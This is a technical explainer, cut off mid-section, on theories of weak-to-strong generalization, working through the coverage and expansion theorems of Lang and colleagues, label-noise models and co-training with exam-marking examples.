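# Coverage, expansion and misfit theories of weak-to-strong generalization when the supervisor is right only in places

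## Learning from a supervisor who is right only in places

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs in machine learning when a capable model trains on labels from a less capable source and becomes more accurate than that source. The source may be a person, a smaller model or a few hand-written rules. The effect interests researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend. People already train models by judging their outputs, but these judgements become less reliable as the outputs become harder to check. If a model can learn correctly from judgements that are partly wrong, people may be able to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

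A person's mistakes usually cluster in the subjects they understand badly. The best-known explanations of weak-to-strong generalization are much harder to apply to these clustered mistakes than to mistakes spread evenly across subjects.

### A person who marks exam answers

Suppose a person is asked to mark exam answers as correct or incorrect, with 1,000 answers in each of five fields. In history, biology and geography, the person gives the right mark 97% of the time. In statistics, the person holds some firm misconceptions and gives the right mark only 29% of the time. The person declines to mark the organic chemistry answers.

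The person is the *supervisor*, and each mark, right or wrong, is a *weak label*. The *student* is a stronger model that has been pretrained (already trained on a large body of general data) and now trains on the weak labels. The 4,000 marked answers are the *covered* inputs, and the 1,000 chemistry answers are the *uncovered* inputs. Of the covered inputs, 3,200 have the right label and 800 have the wrong one, so the supervisor is 80% accurate on covered inputs.

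*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) formalizes this picture. One function gives each input its true label, and a second function, the supervisor, gives each input either a label or a symbol for abstention. The paper divides the inputs into groups so that inputs in the same group share a true label. It assumes that, within each group, the supervisor's error rate on the inputs it labels is above zero and below one half.

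Whether the exam marker meets that assumption depends on how the answers are grouped. If the only groups are the truly correct and the truly incorrect answers, and mistakes are equally common in both, the error rate is 20% in each and the assumption holds. But the theorems also allow finer groups, and if the answers are also divided by field, the statistics groups have an error rate of 71%.

Lang and colleagues distinguish two ways for the student to do well. In *pseudolabel correction*, the student makes fewer errors on covered inputs than the weak labels contain, which here means fewer than 800. In *coverage expansion*, it does well on inputs that received no label, which here means marking chemistry competently without having trained on any chemistry marks.

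### Why not simply copy the supervisor?

It is not obvious that either should happen, because training pushes the student to agree with the weak labels. A student with enough capacity could learn to predict what this person would say, including their misconceptions, and finish at exactly 80%.

A small example from Lang and colleagues shows that a student can simply copy its supervisor. Their supervisor is a crude rule that labels film reviews positive if they contain "incredible" and negative if they contain "horrible", and abstains on the rest. If the student is a classifier that only weighs individual words, it can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. It then fits the weak labels perfectly, repeats all of the rule's mistakes and gives no useful prediction on reviews that contain neither word. Yet a simple classifier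 built on a pretrained model's numerical summary of each review beats the rule on the covered reviews and does reasonably well on the uncovered ones. Since the labels are the same in both cases, part of the explanation has to lie in the student.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, where they replaced the human supervisor with a small language model. They trained the small model on true labels for a task, then used its predictions on fresh examples as weak labels to train a larger model. They also trained a second copy of the larger model on true labels to measure how well it could do with perfect supervision, and called this result the strong ceiling.

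Three accuracies come out of this procedure, and the *performance gap recovered* (PGR) combines them:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with entirely correct labels.

On 22 language-classification datasets, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was very weak and the student was trained with many orders of magnitude more computing power. The largest students often recovered more than 50%. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Results were poorest in reward modelling, the task of predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would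 prefer, where students usually recovered only about 10%. This is a concern because reward modelling is the task closest to how developers actually use human judgements.

Burns and colleagues also found that students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, since their agreement with the supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity for copying and trained on the same objective. Burns and colleagues expected that with unlimited data, naively fitting the labels would produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. Training for a short time on a finite sample seems to partly explain why the students did not imitate their supervisors perfectly.

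Later papers report both worse and better results. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that a student can end up worse than its supervisor when the inputs differ from those the supervisor learned its task from. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which nine AI agents searched for better training methods. On a dataset of chat preferences, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days. Two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning earlier methods.

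That is a very large gain, but the agents achieved it on a pair of small models with unlimited attempts at the scoring system. When the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production-scale model, accuracy rose by half a point, which is within the noise. The supervisor in all these experiments was also a model, so how well the figures apply to human supervisors depends on whether people's errors resemble a small model's.

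### Two supervisors, both 80% accurate

A supervisor's accuracy is an average, so it doesn't show where the errors are. Of the exam marker's 800 wrong marks, 710 are in statistics. These errors are *regional*, because most of them are in one part of the input space. A second person who is 80% accurate in each of the four covered fields makes *scattered* errors, which occur among correct labels at about the same rate everywhere.

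We can roughly calculate how much this can matter for a student that marks each answer by taking the majority of eleven weak labels on similar answers. These answers all come from the same field and have the same true mark, and we assume that errors within a field are independent.

| Supervisor | Field | Weak labels right | Majority of eleven right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors | each of the four fields | 80% | 98.8% |
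| Regional errors | history, biology, geography | 97% | nearly 100% |
| Regional errors | statistics | 29% | 7% |

Pooling labels removes almost all of the first supervisor's errors in the table. With the second supervisor, it corrects the few errors in three fields but makes accuracy in statistics much worse, so overall accuracy falls from 80% to about 77%. Real students do not simply take a majority vote, and a person's misconceptions are not independent draws. Still, any method that relies on the most common label among similar inputs has some version of this problem.

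PGR has the same weakness because it is calculated from three averages. Suppose that a student trained on true labels would score 100% in the three easy fields and 80% in statistics, for a ceiling of 95%. A second student, trained on the exam marker's labels, corrects all of the marker's errors in the easy fields but does no better than the marker in statistics. It scores 82.25%, which gives a PGR of 15%. All of that improvement comes from the easy fields, where the marker made few errors.

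Theory and experiment both show that a supervisor's average accuracy does not determine how well its student does. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) construct two situations in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, and differ only in the direction of their large errors. The student ends with an error of 3 in one situation, better than its supervisors, and 6 in the other, worse than them. The outcome depends on whether the student can represent the large error. Burns and colleagues also found that artificial supervisors with equal accuracy produced widely different results.

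There is also practical evidence that knowing *where* a supervisor is right helps a lot. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a method that uses a small set of true labels to learn when to trust a weak model's labels. Students trained on the labels that pass this filter performed almost as well as students trained on true labels, across general-knowledge questions, mathematics and chess. The exam marker's employer could do something similar with a few hundred answers marked by experts, if experts in statistics are available. The problem is harder when nobody has true labels for the field.

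### Why random noise is the wrong model

Statisticians have studied learning from wrong labels for decades. The classic model is *random classification noise*, which Angluin and Laird proposed in 1988. In this model, each true label is reversed independently with a fixed probability η, below one half.

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out why this kind of noise is so benign. Take any candidate rule for labelling inputs, and let R be the share of inputs on which the rule is truly wrong. The rule can disagree with a noisy label in two ways. Either the rule is wrong and the label survived, with probability (1 − η)R, or the rule is right and the coin reversed the label, with probability η(1 − R). Adding the two gives

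expected disagreement = η + (1 − 2η)R

Because η is below one half, the factor in front of R is positive, so a rule with fewer true errors always has less expected disagreement with the noisy labels. At η = 0.2, the true rule disagrees with 20% of the labels, and a rule that is wrong on a tenth of inputs disagrees with 26%. No rule can get below 20% on fresh examples, because the label flips are independent of the inputs. A student trained to minimize disagreement with the labels will therefore learn the true rule if it has enough data. In the standard bound, the noise multiplies the number of examples needed by 1/(1 − 2η)², which is about 2.8 at η = 0.2.

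When the exam marker replaces the coin, the candidate rules may include one that marks exactly as this person does. That rule matches all the weak labels, while the true rule conflicts with 20% of them. The supervisor's rule is then the best fit, and more data only makes the supervisor easier to copy.

Lang and colleagues point out the central mismatch. When the supervisor is a model or a set of rules, no outside process corrupts the labels. The supervisor's answer, right or wrong, is a fixed function of the input, so it makes the same mistake every time it labels the same input.

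More flexible noise models help only partly. *Massart noise* lets the probability of a wrong label vary from input to input, which fits human experts, who find some cases harder than others. For this type of noise, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove that if the student can choose from a rich enough class of functions, any method that learns to classify the noisy data optimally also learns to classify the clean data optimally. The result requires the probability of a wrong label to stay below one half at every input. Their guarantee includes a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ), where ρ is the highest probability of a wrong label on any input. The factor is 1.7 when ρ is 0.2 and 10 when it is 0.45, and it grows without limit as ρ approaches one half.

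If a supervisor's labels are a fixed function of the input, the probability of error at any given input is either zero or one, so a single wrong label breaks the condition. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) still requires the noisy label to carry information about the true one at each input, "rather than merely agreeing with it on average". The exam marker's labels fail this requirement because they agree with the truth on average but are misleading in statistics.

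A marker might grade the same answer differently on two different days, so perhaps a person can be treated as a noisy source, and for the three good fields this may work well enough. Treating the errors as random doesn't help in statistics, where the chance of a wrong mark is still about 71%. Diochnos similarly observes that labels from a previously trained model may be wrong more than half the time in some parts of the domain. Models of *class-conditional noise* do tolerate an error rate above one half for one of the two true labels, as long as the two rates sum to less than one. But those rates depend only on the true label and are the same across all fields, so they cannot describe a person who fails in one subject.

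Theory developed for labels from hand-written rules has a similar gap. Lang and colleagues apply an earlier error bound from that literature to the case where two classes are equally common and the supervisor has the same coverage and error rate on both. If the supervisor covers 80% of the inputs and mislabels 20% of those, the bound guarantees only that the student is wrong on at most 71% of all inputs, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. The bound is valid but too loose to explain why students beat their supervisors.

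Most theoretical work develops one of two explanations for why a student does not learn the supervisor's systematic mistakes. The first, developed by Lang and colleagues, is that correct labels spread between neighbouring inputs. If wrongly labelled and unlabelled inputs lie close to many correctly labelled ones, a student that treats similar inputs alike will extend the correct labels to them. The second is that the student's representation of the inputs filters out the errors. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) gives the basic theorem, which is that a student whose representation can express the truth but not the supervisor's errors will not learn those errors when it fits the labels.

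## How correct labels can overrule wrong labels nearby

Suppose the exam marker gives the wrong mark to one awkwardly worded history answer but the right mark to five paraphrases of it. A student that gives all six answers the same mark will disagree with five labels if it repeats the wrong mark, but with only one if it gives the right mark. Training the student to agree with the labels therefore favours the right mark, even though the training data doesn't show which label is wrong.

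To turn this reasoning into a theorem, Lang and colleagues had to specify which inputs count as similar, how consistently the student treats them, and how well the correct labels connect to the wrong ones.

### Neighbourhoods, robustness and expansion

A *neighbourhood* function N assigns to each input x a set N(x) of inputs that count as close to it, called its neighbours. The only restriction is symmetry, meaning that if x′ is a neighbour of x, then x is a neighbour of x′. For texts, N(x) could be all fluent paraphrases of x, or all inputs within some distance of x in a model's numerical representation. The neighbourhood of a set U, written N(U), contains every input that is a neighbour of at least one input in U.

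*Robustness* is a property of a classifier f, such as the trained student. Let r(f, x) be the probability that f gives different labels to x and to a randomly drawn neighbour of x. The classifier is η-robust at x if r(f, x) ≤ η. When η = 0, x gets the same label as all of its neighbours. Machine-learning researchers call this adversarial robustness, because even an opponent who picked the worst neighbour could not change the label. The basic theorem uses this strict version, so the student is non-robust at an answer if it gives even one paraphrase of that answer a different mark.

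*Expansion* is a property of the data. Take two sets of inputs, A and B. The data satisfy (c, q)-expansion on (A, B) if every subset U of B that makes up more than a share q of B satisfies

P(N(U) | A) > c · P(U | B)

In the theorem, B contains the correctly labelled inputs of one group and A contains that group's wrongly labelled inputs, so all of them share a true label. If c is 0.9 and U is half of the correctly labelled inputs, then more than 45% of the wrongly labelled inputs must have a neighbour in U. The threshold q exempts small sets from this requirement. If U can be the whole of B, c can't exceed 1, because U's neighbours can't make up more than all of A.

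### What it costs to repeat a wrong label

Suppose the supervisor labels an input x wrongly but labels x′, a neighbour in the same group, correctly. If the student is robust at x and repeats the wrong label there, it also gives that label to x′. The two inputs have the same true label, so the student is wrong on x′ too. It therefore disagrees with the weak label there, which raises its training error.

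The link also works in the other direction. If the student is right and robust at x′, it must be right at x, where it overrules the supervisor. The proof in Lang and colleagues' paper uses this direction.

Counting errors shows why the link is needed. Suppose that 1,000 exam answers are all truly correct, and that the marker has marked 800 of them correct and 200 incorrect. Let k be the number of wrong marks that the student corrects, and m the number of right marks that it overturns. Then

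disagreements with the marker = m + k

true errors = m + (200 − k) = disagreements + 200 − 2k

A student that disagrees with the marker on 200 answers could have made no errors, by correcting all 200 wrong marks, or 400 errors, by overturning 200 right marks and correcting nothing. The training error is the same in both cases. We need a lower limit on k to tell them apart, and expansion and robustness together provide one.

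Suppose c is 0.9, and the student disagrees with the marker on 200 answers and is non-robust on 40. At most 240 answers fall into either group, so the student is right and robust on at least 560 of the 800 correctly marked answers, or 70%. By expansion, more than 63% of the wrongly marked answers (0.9 × 70%) are neighbours of these. The student must be right on those neighbours, so k is above 126 and the student makes fewer than 148 errors, compared with the marker's 200.

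We can then repeat the argument. If more than 126 of the disagreements are corrections, the student overturns a correct mark in fewer than 74, so it is right and robust on more than 70% of the correctly marked answers. That raises the lower limit on k again. After enough rounds, the limit on the student's errors settles at about 75.

### The pseudolabel correction theorem

The general result is Theorem 4.1 in the paper, and it applies to the covered inputs of one group at a time. Let α be the supervisor's error rate on this subset and d the share of its labels with which the student disagrees. Let ρ be the share of inputs on which the student is non-robust, and e the student's true error rate. The premises are:

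- The supervisor makes some errors, but on fewer than half of the inputs in the subset: 0 < α < 1/2.
- The data satisfy (c, q)-expansion from the correctly labelled inputs to the wrongly labelled ones, with q < ¾(1 − 2α). Only sets that some student in the class could generate have to expand.
- The student belongs to that class, and the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the label or is non-robust is at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4.

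In the version that Lang and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, the conclusion is

e ≤ d + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2αρ/(1 − 2α)

Without expansion, the best available bound is e ≤ d + α, which corresponds to the student correcting nothing. Expansion shrinks the α term and makes it negative once c exceeds 2/3. The last term penalizes non-robustness and grows without limit as the supervisor's error rate approaches one half.

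In the example with 1,000 answers, α = 0.2, d = 0.2 and ρ = 0.04. The share of inputs with a disagreement or a non-robust label is at most 0.24. The third premise allows 0.335 when c is 0.9 and 0.245 when c is 0.3, so the student qualifies in both cases, provided the expansion condition holds with q below 0.45. The penalty for non-robustness is 0.027. With c = 0.9, the bound is 0.2 − 0.07 + 0.027, or about 0.157. With c = 0.3, it is 0.2 + 0.11 + 0.027, or about 0.337.

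Theorem 4.1 is a simplified form of a tighter bound in the paper's appendix, which matches the repeated counting above.

| Expansion c | Supervisor's error | Bound from Theorem 4.1 | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 15.7% | 7.5% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 33.7% | 30.9% |

The theorem guarantees that the student beats its supervisor at c = 0.9, but it guarantees nothing useful at c = 0.3. The student may still do well there, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on its error. With these values of α, d and ρ, the guarantee starts at a c of about 0.76 in the simplified version and about 0.61 in the tighter one.

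In the best case, where c = 1, q = 0 and the student is robust everywhere, the tighter bound becomes (d − α)/(1 − 2α). This is the earlier formula for random classification noise, solved for the true error, with α in place of the noise rate η.

Lang and colleagues show that this case arises in *co-training*, a method that Blum and Mitchell proposed in 1998. For example, a supervisor might predict a web page's topic from the links that point to it, while the student uses only the words on the page. If links and words are independent once the topic is known, the supervisor's mistakes are unrelated to the words, so they act as random noise for the student even though they are a fixed function of the input.

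### A student that copies every label

If a student copies all of the weak labels, d is 0 and e equals α. Putting these values into the theorem gives

α ≤ α(1 − 3c/2) + 2αρ/(1 − 2α)

which rearranges to

ρ ≥ 3c(1 − 2α)/4

So a copying student must either be non-robust on at least this share of the subset or fail to meet the theorem's premises. With α = 0.2 and c = 0.9, the share is 40.5%, but the third premise allows at most 33.5%, so the theorem doesn't apply to this student.

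Every perfect copier fails the third premise, as long as c is above zero. A copier changes its label wherever a correctly labelled input has a wrongly labelled neighbour in the same group, so the correctly labelled inputs on which it is robust have no such neighbours. But any student that satisfies the third premise is right and robust on more than a share q of the correctly labelled inputs, and expansion then requires some neighbours of those robust inputs to be wrongly labelled.

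The published version of the paper includes a related proposition that the expansion condition fails whenever the student class contains a function that matches every weak label. But the proof works only if this copier is right and robust on more than a share q of the correctly labelled inputs. A less robust copier doesn't violate expansion, but it isn't robust enough to satisfy the third premise.

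The theory also limits how many of the supervisor's mistakes the student can copy. In the example of 1,000 answers with c = 0.9, if the student accepts all 800 right marks and is non-robust on 40 answers, it is right and robust on at least 95% of the correctly marked answers. It must then correct more than 85.5% (171) of the 200 wrong marks. Overturning some right marks wouldn't help, because each one adds a disagreement and lowers the number of corrections required by less than 0.25. So the student's training error can't fall below about 17% unless the student becomes less robust. This is what Lang and colleagues mean when they call a supervisor's mistakes hard to fit.

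None of this proves that training will avoid copying the wrong labels. A student that fits the labels more and more closely has to become less robust, and eventually the theorem no longer applies to it. The theorem is therefore compatible with Burns and colleagues' expectation that unlimited data would lead to perfect imitation.

### Only the sets that a student can generate

Requiring every large set of correctly labelled inputs to expand would be far too strict. The condition would fail if the correctly labelled inputs with no wrongly labelled neighbours made up more than a share q.

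The proof applies expansion to only one set, the correctly labelled inputs on which the trained student is right and robust. Nobody knows in advance which student will come out of training, so the condition has to cover the corresponding set for every student in the class. A set of correctly labelled inputs doesn't need to expand if no student in the class could be right and robust on exactly those inputs.

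This is how the student's representation enters the theory. A linear classifier on top of a pretrained representation can only divide the inputs with a flat boundary, so it can't single out wrongly labeled inputs that are scattered arbitrarily. A richer class of classifiers can fit the weak labels more closely, which lowers d, but it may also make copying easier, which lowers c. Lang and colleagues note that the better choice depends on the problem.

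Large neural networks seem to be a difficulty here because many of them can memorize their training labels. But the class doesn't have to include every classifier a network could represent. When Lang and colleagues estimate c, they consider only the classifiers their training procedure returns on samples of the data. Restricting the class also makes it possible in principle to check expansion statistically from a finite sample, whereas checking every subset exactly is computationally intractable in general.

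The theorem still takes c and ρ as given and doesn't explain why data would expand or why training would produce a robust student. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) attributes expansion to "overlap" inputs, which contain both a pattern that the supervisor can use and a harder pattern that only the student can use. The student can learn the harder pattern from these inputs and then apply it where the supervisor fails.

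Other researchers derive weak-to-strong generalization from the training of specific models. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) object in *From Linear to Nonlinear* that most earlier theory is limited to abstract frameworks or very simple models. They analyse a small nonlinear image network that learns from a linear one. Moniri and Hassani (2025) show in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that in a form of linear regression, a student can beat its supervisor by compensating for the supervisor's insufficient regularization (the penalty that discourages overfitting). The correction of wrong labels by correct ones nearby is therefore one of several possible mechanisms, and a student's success is not by itself evidence for it.

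### Where the argument came from

The argument grew out of research on *self-training*, in which a model learns from labels that an earlier model predicted. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) proved that the new model can become more accurate than the earlier one without additional true labels.

Their c measures something different. It compares the probability of a set with the probability of that set's own neighbourhood within the same class, so it is normally above 1. They assume that the earlier model mislabels fewer than a third of the inputs in every class, that sets up to the size of its worst error rate expand by a factor of more than 3, and that few inputs lie close to a different class. The student minimizes a weighted sum of its disagreement with the labels and its inconsistency between neighbours. Its error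 is then at most

2/(c − 1) × (the earlier model's error) + 2cμ/(c − 1)

where μ limits the share of inputs that lie close to another class. The first factor is below one when c is above 3. If the earlier model is wrong on 20% of every class and c is 5, the bound is 10% plus 2.5μ.

The proof compares the student's marks with the true marks. In the example of 1,000 answers with 200 wrong marks and c = 5, suppose that a perfectly consistent student repeats 60 of the wrong marks. Those 60 answers have a neighbourhood of at least 300 answers. At most 200 of these carry wrong marks, so at least 100 carry right marks, and the student disagrees with all of those. It also disagrees with the 140 wrong marks that it corrected, which makes at least 240 disagreements with the weak labels. The true marks disagree with only 200, so they fit the weak labels better, and a student that minimizes its objective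 won't repeat 60 mistakes. The same argument rules out repeating more than 50.

Wei and colleagues stress that expansion is a property of all possible inputs, not of the training set, where examples are usually too far apart to be neighbours. For images that a classifier had got wrong, they searched everything an image generator could produce and found correctly classified images close by. The nearest images in a training set of 100,000 were much further away. The student therefore has to learn a function that stays consistent across the gaps between training examples, because correct labels don't pass directly from one example to the next.

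Lang and colleagues changed this framework in several ways. Wei and colleagues start from mistakes and require enough correctly labelled neighbours, while Lang and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 starts from the student's correct answers and requires enough wrongly labelled neighbours. To compare the two results, Lang and colleagues restated the older one in their own terms. Of the two classes of film reviews they measured, one met only their own condition.

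Lang and colleagues also raised the limit on the supervisor's error rate from one third to one half, and they have a separate theorem for inputs the supervisor leaves unlabelled. Under the older theorem, each abstention has to count as a mistake, so the supervisor must label at least two thirds of the inputs. The older guarantee also applies to a student that minimizes an objective containing c, which a developer would have to know, whereas the newer one covers any student that meets the premises, however it was trained.

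### Students that are robust only on average

Wei and colleagues count an input as non-robust if the student labels even one close variant of it differently. Few language models would pass this test, since a long answer has a huge number of paraphrases. Weak-to-strong generalization still occurs in students not trained to resist adversarial inputs, so a good explanation shouldn't depend on adversarial robustness.

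Lang and colleagues therefore prove a version for *average-case robustness*. Let γ be the probability that the student gives different labels to a random input from the subset and a random neighbour of it. By Markov's inequality, the student fails to be η-robust on at most a fraction γ/η of the inputs. If γ is 0.001 and η is 0.025, there are at most 4% of inputs for which the student labels more than 2.5% of the neighbours differently from the input itself.

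This weaker demand on the student requires a stronger condition on the data. Suppose that only a few rare links connect the correctly labelled inputs to the wrongly labelled ones. A student that is allowed some inconsistency could be inconsistent on exactly those links and keep all of the supervisor's mistakes. *Robust expansion* rules this out. It gives each pair of neighbours a weight equal to the product of their probabilities. The robust neighbourhood size of U in A is then

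P₁₋η(U, A) = the smallest P(V | A) among sets V that keep at least a share 1 − η of the weight of all links to U

An opponent may delete a share η of the links to U, by weight, to cut off as much of A as possible. The data satisfy (c, q, η)-robust expansion if the share of A still linked to U is larger than c · P(U | B) for every relevant set U that makes up more than a share q of B. When η is zero, this is ordinary expansion. The correction theorem holds in the same form once robust expansion replaces expansion and ρ counts the inputs at which the student is not η-robust.

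To see how η affects the bound, suppose the supervisor's errors are spread evenly, so that a fifth of every correctly labelled input's neighbours have wrong labels. An opponent who can delete 2.5% of all links (η = 0.025) can cut off an eighth of the wrongly labelled inputs, which leaves c at about 0.875. In general, c is about 1 − 5η. With α and d at 0.2 and γ at 0.001, Theorem 4.1 gives the following bounds.

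| η | Non-robust share, at most | Robust expansion c | Bound on the student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.95 | 18.2% |
| 0.025 | 4% | 0.875 | 16.4% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.5 | 25.7% |

A larger η allows for more inconsistency in the student but also lets the opponent delete more of the links that carry corrections. At η = 0.2, the opponent can delete every link to a wrong label, which leaves no expansion.

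Even with the best choice of η, Theorem 4.1 guarantees an improvement in this case only if the student gives neighbours different labels in fewer than about 1 in 400 random pairs. The tighter bound raises this limit to about 1 in 120. Both figures assume that the inconsistencies fall where they do the most damage, so a student whose inconsistencies fall elsewhere could have more of them and still beat its supervisor.

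## How correctness can reach inputs the supervisor never labelled

The exam marker left every chemistry answer unmarked, so the student has no chemistry marks to learn from. The correction theorem doesn't apply here because it compares the student's answers with weak labels on the same inputs. A guarantee for chemistry needs something that connects the unmarked answers to the marked ones.

### Two views of a web page

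Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, studied how a program could classify university web pages from very few labels. Each page has two *views*: the words on the page and the words in links that point to it. They assumed that either view would be enough to classify the page if the program had plenty of labelled data.

We can draw this as a graph, with page texts on one side, link texts on the other, and a line for each web page joining its text to its link text. Both ends of a line describe the same page, so they must have the same label. Lines that share an end must therefore also have the same label, so one correct label determines the label of every page in its connected component.

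Suppose that component j contains a share Pⱼ of all pages, and that the program simply memorizes labels. After m labelled pages, the probability that it can't deduce the label of a new page is

Σ Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ)ᵐ

With two equally large components, five labels leave about 3% of pages undecided. If there were 1,000 equally common page texts, a program that used one view and memorized the label for each text would still be undecided on 99.5% of pages with the same five labels.

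Blum and Mitchell explain an earlier method by David Yarowsky in the same way. The word "plant" can mean a factory or a living thing, but it usually has only one meaning within a document. If Yarowsky's program can identify the meaning in one sentence, it can give the same label to every other "plant" in the document. It then learns new contexts for that meaning, which help it label the word in other documents.

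The program finds the connections from unlabelled pages, and thin connections take longer to find. Let λ be the probability that a random page falls on the weakest link in a component, meaning the smallest set of pages that joins two parts of it. The program needs at least 1/λ unlabelled pages on average to find a page on that link. A number proportional to (log N)/λ is enough to reveal the whole component, where N is the number of texts on each side. If one page in 10,000 connects two subjects, the program needs about 10,000 unlabelled pages on average before it can carry a label from one subject to the other.

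This simple version assumes that the starting labels are correct, since a wrong label would spread just as easily. Blum and Mitchell's main theorem allows some starting labels to be wrong, but it requires a *weakly useful predictor*. Such a predictor says "yes" reasonably often, and its "yes" predictions are correct more often than "yes" is the right answer overall. For example, the word "handouts" on a page could be a weakly useful predictor that the page is a course home page.

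The theorem also assumes that the two views are independent once the page's type is known, so the mistakes of a links-only predictor act as random noise for a student that reads only the words. If the student's task can be learned despite random noise, unlabelled pages alone can raise a weak predictor to any desired accuracy.

But independence is a very strong assumption. Blum and Mitchell observe that under it, only four labellings are consistent with the unlabelled data: the true one, its exact reverse, "yes" everywhere and "no" everywhere. The unlabelled data therefore almost determine the true labelling before the supervisor labels anything. They remark that their theorem can be read as a reason to doubt the assumption.

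*Co-Training and Expansion* (Balcan, Blum and Yang, 2004) replaced independence with a much weaker condition called expansion. Suppose one learner is confident about some page texts and another is confident about some link texts. Among pages that truly belong to the class, the share on which exactly one learner is confident must be at least a fixed fraction ε of the share on which both are confident or the share on which neither is, whichever is smaller.

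For example, if ε is 0.5, both learners are confident on 20% of the pages, and at least 60% of the pages have no confident learner, then at least 10% must have exactly one confident learner, which can teach the other. Without such pages, neither learner could teach the other anything new, and the remaining pages would stay unlabelled.

In *Co-Training and Expansion*, Balcan and colleagues prove that expansion is enough for co-training to succeed over repeated rounds, and is to some extent necessary. They add that expansion, unlike stronger conditions, explains why the original algorithm works in rounds. In exchange, they need much stronger learners, which must never be confident and wrong. The exam marker has firm misconceptions in statistics, so their labels could start the process in the wrong direction.

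### A supervisor who knows nothing about the target

*A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) allows the supervisor to make mistakes in the region it knows, called the source, and to be wrong about everything in the other region, called the target. It divides both regions into groups and pairs each source group with a target group that has the same true label. For example, pictures of poodles eating dog food might be paired with pictures of Labradors eating meat, with "dog" as the label for both.

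Their theorem has three main premises:

- In each source group, the supervisor gives the true label more often than any other label, by a margin of at least γ. If there are two labels and the supervisor is right 90% of the time, γ is 0.8.
- Each source group and its target group expand together. If the two halves have equal weight, any set that makes up at most half of the combined group has a neighbourhood at least c times as large, or one that fills the whole group. Here c is above 1.
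- The true labels are consistent between close variants of an input, except on a share of inputs smaller than μ.

The student has to be consistent on all but a share μ of the inputs, in the source and target together. Among the functions that meet this condition, it picks the one that agrees best with the supervisor on the source. Training therefore uses unlabelled inputs from the target but none of the supervisor's opinions about them. The student's error on the target is then at most

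max((c + 1)/(c − 1), 3) × 8rμ/γ

where r is the largest ratio between a group's share of the target and its share of the source.

With c = 1.5, r = 1 and γ = 0.8, the bound is 50μ. If one input in 1,000 has an inconsistent true label, the student is wrong on at most 5% of the target. If one in 100 does, the bound is 50%, which is no better than guessing between two labels. The supervisor's accuracy matters much less. With one inconsistent input in 1,000, lowering that accuracy from 90% to 60% reduces γ from 0.8 to 0.2 and raises the bound from 5% to 20%.

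The student may still get some groups completely wrong, but the theorem limits how many inputs those groups can contain. Cai and colleagues also extend the result to cases where a third, unlabelled dataset connects the source to the target. An exam board could use this version by collecting unmarked answers that cover both biology and chemistry.

A training method of this kind, which rewards consistency between altered versions of an image, was tested on a benchmark where the source and target contain different subpopulations of the same classes. It did more than 8% better than methods that try to make the source and target look alike in the student's representation. This result supports the general approach but doesn't show that the images met the theorem's conditions.

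### The coverage theorem

Lang and colleagues give a guarantee for uncovered inputs that doesn't depend on a special training method. It applies to one group of inputs with the same true label. As before, α is the supervisor's error rate on the covered inputs and d is the share of those inputs on which the student disagrees with the weak label. But ρ is now the share of *uncovered* inputs on which the student is non-robust. Theorem 4.2 requires that:

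- uncovered inputs on which the student is wrong and robust expand to the correctly labelled inputs;
- uncovered inputs on which the student is right and robust expand to the wrongly labelled inputs;
- the student fits the labels well enough and is robust enough that d + ρ < c(1 − q − α).

Both expansion conditions apply to every student in the class and exempt sets that make up no more than a share q of the uncovered inputs. The last premise excludes students that are wrong almost everywhere. The student's error on the uncovered inputs is then at most

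(1 + α/(1 − 2α))ρ + max(q, (d − cα)/(c(1 − 2α)))

When α = 0.1, c = 0.8, q = 0, d = 0.15 and ρ = 0.05, the third premise holds because 0.20 is below 0.72. The non-robust inputs contribute 1.125 × 0.05, or about 0.056, and the other term is 0.07/0.64, or about 0.109. The student is therefore wrong on at most about 17% of unlabelled inputs.

We can get the same result by counting. Suppose 1,000 marked answers and 1,000 unmarked chemistry answers are all correct, but the marker wrongly rejected 100 of the marked ones. The student disagrees with the marker on 150 answers and is non-robust on 50 of the chemistry answers.

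The student cannot be wrong and robust on 200 chemistry answers. By expansion, those 20% would have neighbours among more than 16% of the 900 correctly marked answers, which is 144. The student would repeat its mistake on each of these neighbours and so disagree with the marker. It would be right and robust on 750 other chemistry answers, which would have neighbours among more than 60 of the 100 wrongly marked answers. The student would be right on these neighbours too, and so disagree with the marker there as well. That would make more than 204 disagreements, but there are only 150.

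The student can make at most about 116 robust mistakes. Even if it is also wrong on all 50 non-robust answers, it makes at most about 166 mistakes in total.

### Why wrongly labelled neighbours improve the guarantee

A chemistry answer needs neighbours with wrong marks so that we can interpret the student's disagreements with the marker. This seems odd because those marks don't teach the student anything useful.

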